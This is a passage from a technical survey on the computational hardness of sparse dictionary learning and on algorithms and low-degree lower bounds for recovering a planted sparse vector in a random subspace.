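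Gottlieb and Neylon also showed how to turn any approximation algorithm for sparse coding into one for matrix sparsification, with the same approximation factor. Their guarantee, a factor of order N/log N, is weak because any basis is within a factor of N. But they derived conditions under which ℓ1 minimisation, applied to one row at a time, finds the sparsest basis exactly.

Tillmann left open whether approximation within a constant factor is hard assuming only P ≠ NP. He also left open the complexity of two variants of the problem, one that allows an error tolerance and one that minimises the ℓ1 norm of X instead of its number of nonzeros.

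Tillmann considered it unknown, even for m = d, whether deciding if some factorisation has at most k nonzeros belongs to NP, while Gottlieb and Neylon cite McCormick's thesis for a proof that matrix sparsification is NP-complete. When m = d and Y has full row rank, a short argument puts the problem in NP. Suppose BY has at most k nonzeros for some invertible real matrix B. For each row of BY, the vectors b for which bY is zero in the same places are the solutions of linear equations with rational coefficients, so they have a basis of rational vectors with short descriptions. We can replace each row of B in turn with a vector from its basis and keep B invertible, because if every vector in the basis depended on the other rows, the old row would too. The replacements preserve every zero, so the final B is a proof that a computer can check quickly.

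The argument fails with an overcomplete dictionary because the equations are quadratic. *An Incidence Geometry approach to Dictionary Learning* (2014) studies such systems when the support of each code, the set of atoms it uses, is fixed. For generic data, the paper's initial system has finitely many solutions for the atoms, but these may be complex numbers, and the overcomplete case remains open.

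### Two atoms are enough

Many practitioners accept some error and minimise ‖Y − AX‖², the sum of squared errors over all entries, subject to at most s nonzeros in each column of X. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, proved that this problem is NP-hard even with one nonzero per sample (s = 1) and two atoms (m = 2). In that case, the task is to divide the data into two groups and fit a line through the origin to each, with one atom spanning each line.

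Their reduction starts from the densest cut problem, which asks how to divide a graph's vertices into groups P and Q to maximise |E(P,Q)|/(|P||Q|), the number of edges between the groups divided by the number possible. The reduction gives each edge an arbitrary direction and turns each vertex into a data vector with one coordinate per edge. The coordinate is 1 if the edge leaves the vertex, −1 if it enters, and 0 otherwise.

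Suppose at first that every nonzero coefficient must equal 1. Each group then has to be approximated by a single point, and the best point is the group's average. An edge inside a group contributes a 1 and a −1, which average to zero, so its squared error is 2. For an edge between the groups, the average is ±1/|P| on one side and ±1/|Q| on the other, and the squared errors are 1 − 1/|P| and 1 − 1/|Q|. Since |P| + |Q| = N, the total is

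2|E| − |E(P,Q)|·(1/|P| + 1/|Q|) = 2|E| − N·|E(P,Q)|/(|P||Q|).

The smallest error therefore corresponds to the densest cut.

In dictionary learning the coefficients are free, which can change the best grouping. For example, a path of three vertices gives the data vectors (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). The densest cut separates the middle vertex from the two ends, and fitting a point to each group gives an error of 1. With lines through the origin instead of points, grouping the middle vertex with one end gives an error of only about 0.38.

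Razaviyayn and colleagues fix this by adding a row to Y with the same large number, M = 6N⁷, in every column. This moves all the data to a distant plane. A line through the origin meets that plane in at most one point, so fitting a line to a group is again almost the same as choosing a point. If each atom is scaled so that its first entry is M, a coefficient that differs from 1 by t adds M²t² to the error, which forces every coefficient in an optimal solution to within 1/(3N⁶) of 1. The remaining variation in the coefficients changes the minimum error by at most 28/(3N³), while cuts of different density have errors at least 16/N³ apart. Knowing the minimum to within 1/N³ is therefore enough to determine the density of the densest cut.

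Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm can always come within ε of the minimum error in time polynomial in N, d and 1/ε. Here ε is an absolute amount, so the theorem does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within, say, 10% of the minimum.

### The source of the hardness

| | Tillmann | Razaviyayn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fewest nonzeros in X with AX = Y | Smallest squared error |
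| Atoms | m = d, growing with the graph | m = 2 |
| Nonzeros allowed per sample | No limit | s = 1 |
| Finding the codes if A is known | Multiply Y by A⁻¹ | Choose the better of two atoms for each sample |
| Hard choice | A basis of the row space | A division of the samples into two groups |

In both cases sparse coding with the final dictionary is easy, so the hardness comes from choosing the dictionary. For fixed s, a sparse coding algorithm can try every support for each sample separately. In dictionary learning, the samples share the atoms, so their supports have to be chosen jointly, from C(m,s)^N combinations. With two atoms, one nonzero per sample and 100 samples, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Given the correct division of these samples into two groups, one per atom, a singular value decomposition of each group would quickly give the best atoms.

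The dimension also matters. It is |E| + 1 in the densest-cut reduction, so it grows with the graph. When the dimension d and the sparsity s are constants, *An Incidence Geometry approach to Dictionary Learning* gives a linear-time algorithm for generic data.

Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) proved in *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support* that least-squares factorisation can be NP-hard even when the positions of the nonzeros in both factors are given. Their proof reduces from the problem of fitting a rank-one matrix to a table with missing entries. One atom, shared by all the columns, provides the rank-one fit. Each column also has a private atom that may be nonzero only where that column's entries are missing, so it can match any values there, and only the errors on known entries count. Unlike ordinary dictionary learning, these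 instances prescribe zeros in the atoms as well as in the codes, so the result doesn't show that finding a dense dictionary is hard once the codes' supports are known.

*A Model for Combinatorial Dictionary Learning and Inference* (2024) treats data vectors as images composed of objects, and studies the problem of deciding whether a given number of objects can generate a given collection of images. It proves that this problem is NP-hard when each image contains exactly two objects, even if the lengths of the objects in each image are known. The proof is a reduction from set splitting, the problem of colouring elements with two colours so that no set in a collection has only one colour.

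### The best dictionary and the true dictionary

The data in these proofs encode graphs or other combinatorial problems, and no true dictionary generated them. The densest-cut instances may not have a good dictionary at all. The density of a cut is at most 1, so, leaving aside the constant row, two atoms with coefficients of 1 can reduce the squared error from 2|E| by at most N. For a graph with 100 vertices and 2,000 edges, the reduction is at most 100 out of 4,000, or 2.5%. The same instance has 100 samples in 2,001 dimensions and only two atoms, so its dictionary is far from overcomplete.

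More fundamentally, the theorems concern the optimum of an objective, which need not be the dictionary that generated the data. Suppose the true atoms behind the 2 × 4 example were (1, 0) and (0, 1). The true code matrix would then be Y itself, with six nonzeros. The optimum has five, and every dictionary that achieves it contains an atom along (1, 1), which is not a true atom. A perfect solver for the NP-hard problem would therefore fail to recover the true dictionary. With more samples and continuously distributed coefficients, this failure becomes very unlikely, because two samples that use both atoms almost never point in the same direction.

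Conversely, an algorithm can recover true dictionaries from typical data even if it cannot optimise the objective on every input. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) credits Spielman and colleagues with the first polynomial-time guarantees for learning a dictionary that generated the data. Their 2012 result assumes complete dictionaries and random sparse codes, so it does not conflict with Tillmann's worst-case theorem for m = d.

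Practical uses may not need the optimum either. After their hardness proof, Razaviyayn and colleagues presented algorithms that are guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. They tested their method by removing noise from a standard test image and compared it with K-SVD, a popular dictionary learning method that also has no guarantee of finding the optimum. Their method scored 30.9 decibels to K-SVD's 32.4 at the lowest noise level, and 22.0 to 21.7 at the highest (higher is better). A fixed dictionary of cosine waves did about as well, scoring 32.0 and 21.7, so good denoising is not evidence that a method has found a true dictionary.

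Proving that recovery is hard would require a reduction that turns every graph into data resembling random draws from the model, and nobody has found one. Smoothed and semi-random models, which lie between the worst case and fully random data, need separate arguments.

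## 2012 to 2022: algorithms for a sparse vector planted in a random subspace

Although finding the sparsest vector in an arbitrary subspace is NP-hard, researchers found several efficient algorithms for random subspaces between 2012 and 2022. The first came from the study of complete dictionaries.

### From a dictionary to its row space

Suppose the dictionary is complete and there is no noise. Then X = A⁻¹Y, as in matrix sparsification, so the rows of X form a basis of the row space of Y. This is a d-dimensional subspace of ℝᴺ that the observer can compute. Row j of X lists the coefficients of atom j in all N samples, so only about ρN of its entries are nonzero. Finding the d rows of X up to scale gives X, and linear algebra then gives A.

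Other vectors in this subspace are usually much denser. If d = 100, ρ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, each row of X has about 500 nonzeros. The sum of two rows has about 975, since their nonzeros overlap in about 25 places, and a combination of all 100 rows has about 9,940. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that for random codes, if ρ is below some constant and N is at least a constant times d log d, then with high probability every row has at most (10/9)ρN nonzeros and every combination of two or more rows has more than (11/9)ρN. The sparsest vectors in the row space are therefore the rows of X, and the data determine the dictionary up to order and scale.

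For d = 100, d log d is about 460, compared with the 30 billion samples in the general uniqueness theorem from the first section. When ρ is about 1/d, no method can succeed with many fewer than d log d samples, because some atom would probably never appear in the data.

To find the sparse rows efficiently, Spielman and colleagues replaced the number of nonzeros with the ℓ1 norm and solved linear programs of the form

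minimise ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1.

The constraint excludes the useless answer w = 0. Substituting c = Aᵀw and b = A⁻¹r turns the program into

minimise ‖cᵀX‖₁ subject to bᵀc = 1.

The algorithm cannot solve this second form directly, since A and X are unknown, but the form is useful for choosing r. If ‖cᵀX‖₁ were exactly proportional to ‖c‖₁, the minimizer c would have its only nonzero entry where b is largest, and wᵀY would be a multiple of a single row of X. For random codes the proportionality holds only approximately, which is good enough if b is sparse and its largest entry is clearly larger than the rest.

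Setting r to one of the data vectors makes b the code of that sample, which is sparse. Setting r to the sum of two data vectors works better because their codes' coefficients can add up to an entry that stands out where the codes overlap. Gottlieb and Neylon had earlier suggested using coordinate vectors for r, but this fails when, for example, A is a Hadamard matrix, because all entries of b then have the same magnitude.

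The resulting algorithm, ER-SpUD, solves a program for each pair of samples and keeps the d sparsest independent results. It recovers the dictionary with high probability when ρ is at most a small constant times 1/√d and N is at least of order d² log² d. Spielman and colleagues conjectured that about d log d samples suffice. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) and *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) both studied this conjecture using slightly modified versions of the algorithm.

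More samples do not let the method handle denser codes. Taking c along the largest entry of b gives an objective value of about ρN/√(log d). Spreading c evenly over all the nonzero entries of b, with matching signs, gives about N/√d, because many terms in cᵀX cancel. Once ρ is well above √(log d / d), the spread-out choice gives the smaller value, and the program returns a mixture of rows. With d = 10,000, the method therefore handles codes with up to roughly 100 nonzeros, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

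### One sparse vector among Gaussian ones

The row space of Y contains d sparse vectors. Demanet and Hand (2013), in *Scaling Law for Recovering the Sparsest Element in a Subspace*, studied the planted sparse vector problem, a simpler model with only one. Let v be a sparse vector with N entries, and let g₂, …, g_d be vectors with N independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance 1/N. The observer receives an arbitrary basis of the subspace spanned by v, g₂, …, g_d and must find v up to sign and scale. The length N corresponds to the number of samples in dictionary learning.

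Most results concern two random choices of v:

- In a Bernoulli–Gaussian vector, each entry is zero with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(ρN).
- In a Bernoulli–Rademacher vector, each entry is zero with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise +1/√(ρN) or −1/√(ρN) with equal probability.

With this scaling, v has length about 1, like the Gaussian vectors. At ρ = 1, a Bernoulli–Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so it can't be distinguished from the others. A Bernoulli–Rademacher vector with ρ = 1 has no zeros, but it differs from a Gaussian vector because all its entries have the same absolute value.

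With unlimited computation, one could search the subspace for the sparsest vector. Demanet and Hand noted that this is v, with probability 1, as long as v has at most N − d nonzeros. One could also minimise the ratio ‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ over the subspace. This ratio is √(ρN) for a vector with ρN nonzeros of equal size, compared with about 0.8√N for a Gaussian vector. Qu, Sun and Wright (2014), in *Finding a sparse vector in a subspace*, proved that the minimiser is v when ρ is below some constant and d is at most cN for a small constant c. Minimising the ratio by trying a fine grid of directions takes time exponential in d, so the question is how close an efficient algorithm can come to these limits.

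Demanet and Hand adapted the linear programs. For each coordinate i, their algorithm finds the vector z in the subspace with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those with z(i) = 1, and it then picks the sparsest of the N results. They proved that one of the programs returns v if v has at most cN/√(d log N) nonzeros. Apart from the logarithm, this is the condition ρ ≪ 1/√d. (Here a ≪ b means that a is smaller than b by at least some power of log N.)

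The Gaussian vectors set this limit. Suppose each is multiplied by its own i-th entry, and the sum of the results is rescaled so that its i-th entry is 1. The contributions mostly cancel at the other coordinates, leaving entries of size about 1/√d and an ℓ1 norm of about N/√d. If the nonzero entries of v have equal size and are scaled to ±1, its ℓ1 norm is ρN, so the Gaussian combination has the smaller norm above ρ = 1/√d. Qu and colleagues pointed out that the most natural semidefinite relaxation fails at the same density.

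A much simpler method does about as well. It forms the N × d matrix whose columns are the basis vectors and computes the squared length of each row. Rotating the basis does not change these lengths, so we can take the columns to be v, g₂, …, g_d. The squared length of row i is then v_i² plus a sum of d − 1 squared Gaussians, which is about d/N with fluctuations of order √d/N. Where v is nonzero, v_i² is about 1/(ρN). The longest rows therefore reveal the nonzeros of v when ρ ≪ 1/√d, as Mao and Wein observed in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021). Demanet and Hand had considered a similar method but expected it to be less robust than linear programming, because it relies on the exact distribution of the random vectors.

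### Fourth powers

Later algorithms used the ℓ4 norm to handle denser vectors. For a unit vector z, ‖z‖₄⁴ is the sum of the fourth powers of its entries, which is large when most of the weight is on a few coordinates. If z has k nonzero entries of equal magnitude, each has square 1/k, so the sum is k · (1/k²) = 1/k. The sum ranges from 1/N, when all N entries have equal magnitude, to 1, when only one is nonzero. On average it is 3/N for a Gaussian vector, 3/(ρN) for a Bernoulli–Gaussian one and 1/(ρN) for a Bernoulli–Rademacher one.

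Averages of the first, second and third powers of the entries do not distinguish v from a Gaussian vector. The entries of v have mean zero and variance 1/N, the same as Gaussian entries, and their third moment is also zero because positive and negative values are equally likely. Similarly, the covariance in the hexagon example did not reveal the atoms.

Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2013), in *Rounding Sum-of-Squares Relaxations*, looked for a vector in the subspace with a large ratio of ℓ4 to ℓ2 norm. Maximising a degree-four polynomial over the unit sphere is hard in general, so they used the sum-of-squares method. Its semidefinite program assigns a number to every polynomial up to a fixed degree, as if averaging the polynomial over some distribution of solutions. The numbers must satisfy a few rules that hold for true averages: the constant 1 gets the value 1, the value of a sum is the sum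 of the values, and no square gets a negative value. A rounding procedure then extracts a vector from these numbers. The method works because the proof that Gaussian combinations have small ℓ4 norms can be written using only these rules, so it also applies to the program's output.

The algorithm recovers v when ρ is at most a constant times min(1, N/d²). For d up to √N, a constant fraction of the entries can be nonzero. The guarantee improves on the linear programs when d is below N^(2/3). Qu and colleagues estimated the running time at about N⁷, which is impractical because N = 1,000 would take on the order of 10²¹ steps.

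They proposed a faster algorithm, based on the ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norms. Let Z be an N × d matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. The algorithm keeps a unit vector q of d weights and alternates between two steps:

1. Compute Zq and move every entry towards zero by 1/√N, replacing entries smaller than that with zero.
2. Choose the unit vector q for which Zq is closest to the result.

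The algorithm runs once from each row of Z, because rows in which v is nonzero are better starting points than a random vector. The weights that produce v form a unit vector in d dimensions, and a random start has an inner product of only about 1/√d with it. A row in which v is nonzero has a component of about 1/√(ρN) along that vector and a total length of about √(d/N), so after normalisation the inner product is about 1/√(ρd). After each run, a linear program corrects the remaining error, and the algorithm keeps the result with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Qu and colleagues proved that this recovers v for ρ up to a constant when N is at least of order d⁴ log d, or roughly d ≪ N^(1/4).

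### The spectral method

Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2015), in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, replaced the semidefinite program with a single eigenvector computation. Let z₁, …, z_N be the rows of Z, written as column vectors. For a unit vector q, the entries of Zq are the inner products z_i·q, so

‖Zq‖₄⁴ = Σ (z_i·q)⁴ = (q⊗q)ᵀ M (q⊗q), where M = Σ (z_i z_iᵀ) ⊗ (z_i z_iᵀ).

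Here q⊗q is the list of all d² products of two entries of q, and M is a d² × d² matrix whose entries have degree four in the data. If the subspace contains v, M has an eigenvalue of at least about 1/(ρN). If it does not, all of M's eigenvalues are of order 1/N except one, whose eigenvector is far from the form q⊗q. Computing the eigenvalues could therefore detect v, but M has 10¹² entries when d = 1,000.

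Hopkins and colleagues shrank M with an operation called the partial trace, which replaces each term P⊗Q by the trace of P times Q. The trace of z_i z_iᵀ is the squared length of row i, so the result is the d × d matrix

Σ ‖z_i‖² z_i z_iᵀ.

Without the weights ‖z_i‖², this sum would be the identity matrix and would contain no information about v. The rows in which v is nonzero are slightly longer on average and have a larger component in the direction of v. Giving longer rows more weight therefore makes the sum larger in the direction of v than in other directions. This can work even when no single row is long enough to stand out, because the sum combines weak evidence from all N rows.

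For a Gaussian basis, the simple weighted sum works only up to about d = N^(1/3) when ρ is constant. The unweighted sum is then only approximately the identity, and its random errors, multiplied by the average weight d/N, hide the signal. Subtracting the average weight from each row's weight removes most of this noise. Mao and Wein's version of the matrix is

M̂ = Σ (‖z_i‖² − (d−1)/N) z_i z_iᵀ − (3/N) I.

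Its average is easy to work out. Rotating the basis only rotates M̂, so suppose again that the columns of Z are v, g₂, …, g_d, and that v has length one. The weight of row i is then v_i² on average, and the sum has the following entries:

- The top left entry, which belongs to v, has the average Σ v_i² · v_i² = ‖v‖₄⁴.
- Each other diagonal entry is a sum of weights times squared Gaussians. The v_i² in the weights contributes Σ v_i²/N = 1/N. Another 2/N comes from the fact that a row with a large Gaussian entry is also longer. The average is therefore 3/N.
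- The off-diagonal entries have the average zero, because each Gaussian entry is as likely to be positive as negative.

Subtracting 3/N along the diagonal leaves only the top left entry, ‖v‖₄⁴ − 3/N. The average of M̂ therefore has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector gives the weights that produce v. The algorithm computes the eigenvector of M̂ whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value and multiplies it by Z to estimate v. Hopkins and colleagues showed that, up to logarithmic factors, the spectral method runs in time Nd, which is no more than the time needed to read the input.

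It remains to compare this signal with the noise. The weights fluctuate by about √d/N, and each row has a squared length of about d/N. The variance of the sum is then of order (d/N²) · (d/N) = d²/N³, which gives random errors of size d/N^(3/2). The signal is of order 1/(ρN), so it exceeds the noise when

dρ ≪ √N.

Hopkins and colleagues made a similar comparison in their overview, but their theorem covers only d ≪ √N. Mao and Wein proved that the weaker condition dρ ≪ √N is enough, provided that d ≪ N and the fourth moment of v is not too close to that of a Gaussian vector. The difficult case was an arbitrary orthonormal basis. Making the columns orthonormal changes the length of every row by an amount that depends on all the others, so they bounded the effect by comparing M̂ with matrices that leave out one row at a time. This also let them bound the error in each entry of the estimate of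 v. For a Bernoulli–Rademacher vector, one can then recover v exactly by setting the estimate's small entries to zero and giving the rest the same magnitude.

The requirement on the fourth moment rules out few cases. For a Bernoulli–Gaussian vector, the signal is (3/N)(1/ρ − 1), which vanishes only at ρ = 1. For a Bernoulli–Rademacher vector, it is (1/N)(1/ρ − 3), which vanishes at ρ = 1/3 and is negative for larger ρ. A negative signal is just as useful, because v then corresponds to the lowest eigenvalue. The method can therefore find even a vector of random signs, which has no zeros, when d ≪ √N. At ρ = 1/3, Mao and Wein cite a later method of degree six that works for d ≪ N^(1/3).

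### What the algorithms achieve

The table ignores constants and logarithms. Its last column gives the largest density each guarantee allows for N = 1,000,000 and d = 2,000.

| Method | Condition | Running time | Largest ρ in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (Demanet and Hand) | ρ ≪ 1/√d | Polynomial | 0.02 |
| Sum of squares (Barak and colleagues) | d√ρ ≲ √N, ρ below a constant | About N⁷ | 0.25 |
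| Alternating directions (Qu and colleagues) | d ≪ N^(1/4), ρ below a constant | About N²d⁵ | None, since d must be below about 30 |
| Spectral (Hopkins and colleagues) | d ≪ √N, ρ below a constant | About Nd | None, since d must be below about 1,000 |
| Spectral (Mao and Wein) | dρ ≪ √N, d ≪ N | About Nd | 0.5 |
| Exhaustive search | d ≤ cN, ρ below a constant | Exponential in d | A constant |

Mao and Wein's condition includes all the earlier efficient ones, up to logarithmic factors. For constant ρ, however, the spectral method needs N to be about d², while exhaustive search needs only order d. They also proved a matching lower bound for low-degree polynomials in the Bernoulli–Gaussian case, which the next section explains. Lattice algorithms later closed the gap with exhaustive search for noiseless Bernoulli–Rademacher vectors.

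In simulations, Qu and colleagues' algorithm did much better than their theorem guarantees, and seemed to need only about d log d samples at constant ρ. These results do not show that it beats the spectral condition, because for ρ = 0.2 and N = 5d log N, two settings from their tests, dρ stays below √N until d is about 1,400. Experiments with smaller d therefore cannot distinguish the two growth rates.

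### The same problem as one hidden direction in N samples

The planted vector problem becomes non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA) if we treat the N rows of the N × d matrix Z as data vectors in d dimensions, instead of working with its d long columns as before. NGCA is the task of finding the one direction in which otherwise Gaussian data are not Gaussian.

To see why, suppose the observer receives the basis v, g₂, …, g_d after a random rotation:

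Z = [v g₂ … g_d] Q,

where Q is a random d × d orthogonal matrix with rows u, q₂, …, q_d. Row i of Z is then

z_i = v_i u + g₂(i) q₂ + … + g_d(i) q_d.

The vectors q₂, …, q_d form an orthonormal basis of the space perpendicular to u, and their coefficients are independent Gaussians of variance 1/N. Row i is therefore Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to u, and its component along u is v_i. If the entries of v are independent draws from one distribution, the rows are N independent samples from a distribution that is non-Gaussian only along u.

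The argument also works in reverse. If N samples of this kind form the rows of Z, their components along u form v, and their coordinates in any orthonormal basis of the space perpendicular to u form the Gaussian columns g₂, …, g_d. Finding u is equivalent to finding v, because v = Zu, and with at least d samples one can solve this equation for u when v is known.

This equivalence holds for a rotated Gaussian basis. An arbitrary basis of the same subspace contains less information; for example, it does not reveal the length of v. Any algorithm that works for an arbitrary basis also solves NGCA, because one can always make the columns of Z orthonormal first. Mao and Wein's guarantee therefore applies to NGCA, where N is the number of samples and the condition dρ ≪ √N becomes N ≫ ρ²d². With d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, ρ²d² is 10,000, whereas exhaustive search needs on the order of 1,000 samples.

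The second form also shows how the planted problem simplifies dictionary learning. With an orthogonal dictionary, a data vector is y = x₁a₁ + … + x_d a_d, where all the coefficients are sparse. NGCA keeps one sparse coefficient and makes the others Gaussian. Only the atom with the sparse coefficient can then be recovered, because Gaussian coefficients of equal variance have the same distribution in every rotated basis.

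Ding and Hua (2023), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem*, extended the equivalence to noisy planted vectors. If the observer's subspace contains v + σg₁ instead of v, where g₁ is another Gaussian vector, each sample's component along u is v_i plus independent Gaussian noise, and the components perpendicular to u are unaffected.

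## 2019 to 2022: low-degree polynomials and the barrier for a planted sparse vector

The spectral method finds a planted sparse vector when dρ ≪ √N, while exhaustive search works for d up to a constant fraction of N. To test whether a better algorithm could close this gap, Mao and Wein used the low-degree method, which measures how well polynomials in the data can detect a planted vector. The method grew out of research on sum-of-squares lower bounds. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2019) introduces the method without assuming that background.

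### Two distributions and the best possible test

The method starts from a detection problem. It is easiest to treat the N rows of the data matrix as samples in d dimensions, as in NGCA, and to multiply everything by √N so that the Gaussian coordinates have variance 1. The data then come from one of two distributions:

- Under the null distribution Q, all Nd entries are independent standard Gaussians.
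- Under the planted distribution P, we first draw a random unit vector u. Each sample is standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to u. Its component x along u is zero with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise Gaussian with variance 1/ρ.

A test maps the data Y to "null" or "planted". It succeeds if both error probabilities tend to zero as N grows.

With unlimited computation, the best test uses the likelihood ratio L(Y) = P(Y)/Q(Y), which compares how probable the data are under the two distributions. According to a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of false alarms detects more than one that answers "planted" whenever L exceeds a threshold. The size of L also limits every other test. Write ‖L‖² for the average of L² under the null. For any event A, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

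P(A) ≤ ‖L‖ · √Q(A).

For example, if ‖L‖ = 2, a test with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 detects the planted vector at most 2% of the time. So if ‖L‖ stays bounded as N grows, no test succeeds.

For the planted sparse vector, L may not exist, because some data sets are possible under P but have probability zero under Q. About (1 − ρ)N samples have x = 0 and therefore lie in the hyperplane perpendicular to u. Any d vectors in that hyperplane are linearly dependent, whereas d samples from the null are linearly independent with probability 1. Searching for d dependent samples therefore distinguishes the two distributions once (1 − ρ)N is somewhat larger than d, but the search is infeasible in practice. With N = 1,000,000, d = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, a random set of d samples is dependent with probability about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰.

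### Restricting the test to polynomials

The norm ‖L‖ is also the solution to an optimisation problem. It is the largest value that the ratio

E_P[f] / √E_Q[f²]

can take over all functions f of the data, where E_P and E_Q are averages under the two distributions. A function with a large ratio is typically large on planted data and small on null data.

The low-degree method solves the same maximization problem over polynomials of degree at most D in the entries of Y. Mao and Wein call the maximum the advantage, written Adv here. When L exists, its orthogonal projection onto these polynomials is the one that best approximates L under the null, and Adv is the norm of that projection.

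The advantage is never below 1, because f can be a constant. If f is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the null, its mean under the planted distribution is at most √(Adv² − 1). So when the advantage is 2, the two means differ by at most √3, or about 1.7 null standard deviations, for any choice of f.

Wein says that a polynomial strongly separates two distributions if the difference between its means becomes arbitrarily large compared with both standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that a threshold halfway between the means gives a successful test. Weak separation requires only that the difference be at least a constant fraction of the standard deviations, which is enough to do better than guessing. *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing* (2026) states that a bounded advantage rules out strong separation, and that an advantage that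 tends to 1 also rules out weak separation.

The edge count in the planted clique problem is a simple example. In a random graph with a million vertices, the count has a standard deviation of about 350,000. A planted clique of 1,000 vertices adds about 250,000 edges, or 0.7 standard deviations. A clique of 5,000 vertices adds about 6.2 million edges, or nearly 18 standard deviations, so counting edges is enough to detect it.

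### Algorithms that polynomials can imitate

Many of the best algorithms for such problems are spectral, and polynomials of fairly low degree can imitate them. Suppose that all eigenvalues of a symmetric d × d matrix M lie between −1 and 1 under the null, and that one eigenvalue is 1 + ε under the planted distribution. The trace of M²ᵏ is the sum of the 2k-th powers of the eigenvalues. It is at most d under the null and at least (1 + ε)²ᵏ under the planted distribution, so it can distinguish the two once

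k > log d / (2 log(1 + ε)).

k = 37 is enough for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. If the entries of M have degree four in the data, as in Mao and Wein's spectral method, the trace has degree 8k = 296. Raising d to a million only doubles k, because the required degree grows like log d.

Approximate message passing is a family of algorithms that repeatedly multiply by the data matrix and apply a simple function to each entry of the result. Wein cites proofs that low-degree polynomials match the performance of a constant number of these rounds in several problems. Some problems of size n need about log n rounds or a spectral starting point, and no general proof covers those cases yet.

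These examples motivate a rule of thumb that connects degree to running time. A polynomial of degree D in n variables has up to about nᴰ terms, so evaluating it term by term takes roughly nᴰ time, or exp(D log n). In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins proposed a converse that, for natural statistical problems, algorithms running in time exp(D) do no better than polynomials of degree about D, up to logarithmic factors. The rule therefore equates degree D with a running time of about exp(D), so polynomial time corresponds to a degree of about log n. To be safe, researchers usually rule out slightly higher degrees, such as (log n)^1.1.

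The converse can't hold for every problem. For example, the determinant of a d × d matrix has degree d, but a computer can find it in about d³ steps. Researchers who use the rule assume that such shortcuts don't help with natural, noisy problems. Wein lists dozens of problems in which the degree needed appears to match the best known running time. The evidence is weaker for algorithms slower than polynomial time, because by 2025 nobody had shown that polynomials of degree well above log n succeed where those algorithms do.

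### The calculation for a hidden direction

Computing the advantage requires polynomials that are uncorrelated under the null. For a standard Gaussian variable z, these are the Hermite polynomials:

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6, h₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, …

The average of h_j(z)h_k(z) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Multiplying Hermite polynomials of different entries of Y gives a basis for all polynomials in the data with the same property. If f is a sum of basis polynomials with coefficients f₁, f₂, …, then E_Q[f²] is the sum of the squared coefficients, and E_P[f] is the sum of f_i b_i, where b_i is the average of the i-th basis polynomial under the planted distribution. The ratio is largest when the coefficients are proportional to the b_i, so

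Adv² = Σ b_i².

If u is known, we can rotate the data so that u is the first coordinate axis. Any basis polynomial that involves another coordinate then has mean zero, because the other coordinates are still standard Gaussian. The remaining basis polynomials are products of terms h_k(x), one for each sample, so their means depend only on c_k = E[h_k(x)].

These numbers measure how the distribution of x differs from a Gaussian. If its first k moments match those of a Gaussian, then c₁, …, c_k are all zero. For a Bernoulli–Gaussian x, c₁ and c₃ vanish by symmetry and c₂ vanishes because the variance is 1. The fourth moment is 3/ρ instead of 3, so

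c₄ = (3/ρ − 6 + 3)/√24 = 3(1/ρ − 1)/√24.

In the actual problem u is unknown, and P is an average over all directions. Squaring an average produces a double average, over two independent random directions u and u′. Let τ be their inner product, called the overlap. If the true direction is u′, a sample's component along u is τx + √(1−τ²)z, where z is an independent standard Gaussian. The average of h_k for this mixture is τᵏc_k. For k = 2, for instance, the average square is τ²E[x²] + 1 − τ², and subtracting 1 leaves τ²(E[x²] − 1). Combining these facts, Mao and Wein obtained

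Adv² = Σ E[τᵏ] · S_k, summed over k = 0, 1, …, D,

where S_k is the sum of the products c²_{α₁} c²_{α₂} ⋯ c²_{α_N} over all ways of dividing the total degree k into α₁ + … + α_N among the N samples. S_k is the signal that would be available if u were known, and E[τᵏ] is the fraction that survives when it is not. In high dimensions this fraction is small, because two random directions are nearly perpendicular and τ is typically about 1/√d.

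The term for k = 0 is 1, and the terms for k = 1, 2 and 3 are zero. For k = 4, all four degrees must go to the same sample, so S₄ = Nc₄². Since E[τ⁴] = 3/(d(d+2)), the term is

(3/(d(d+2))) · N · (3/8)(1/ρ − 1)² ≈ (9/8) · N(1/ρ − 1)²/d².

Up to constants, this is N/(ρ²d²) unless ρ is close to 1. It is large when N ≫ ρ²d², which is when the spectral method works, and small when N ≪ ρ²d².

Higher degrees do not move this threshold. Suppose r samples share a total degree of k. There are at most about Nʳ ways to choose them. If we ignore factors that depend only on k, the product of their c² values is about ρ^(2r−k) and E[τᵏ] is about d^(−k/2). Each of the r samples needs a degree of at least 4, so r is at most k/4. When Nρ² is above 1, the largest contribution comes from r = k/4 and equals

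(N/(ρ²d²))^(k/4).

The same ratio therefore controls every term. The table gives the first nonzero terms of the exact formula after the constant, for N = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1.

| Dimension d | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 24 | 48,000 |
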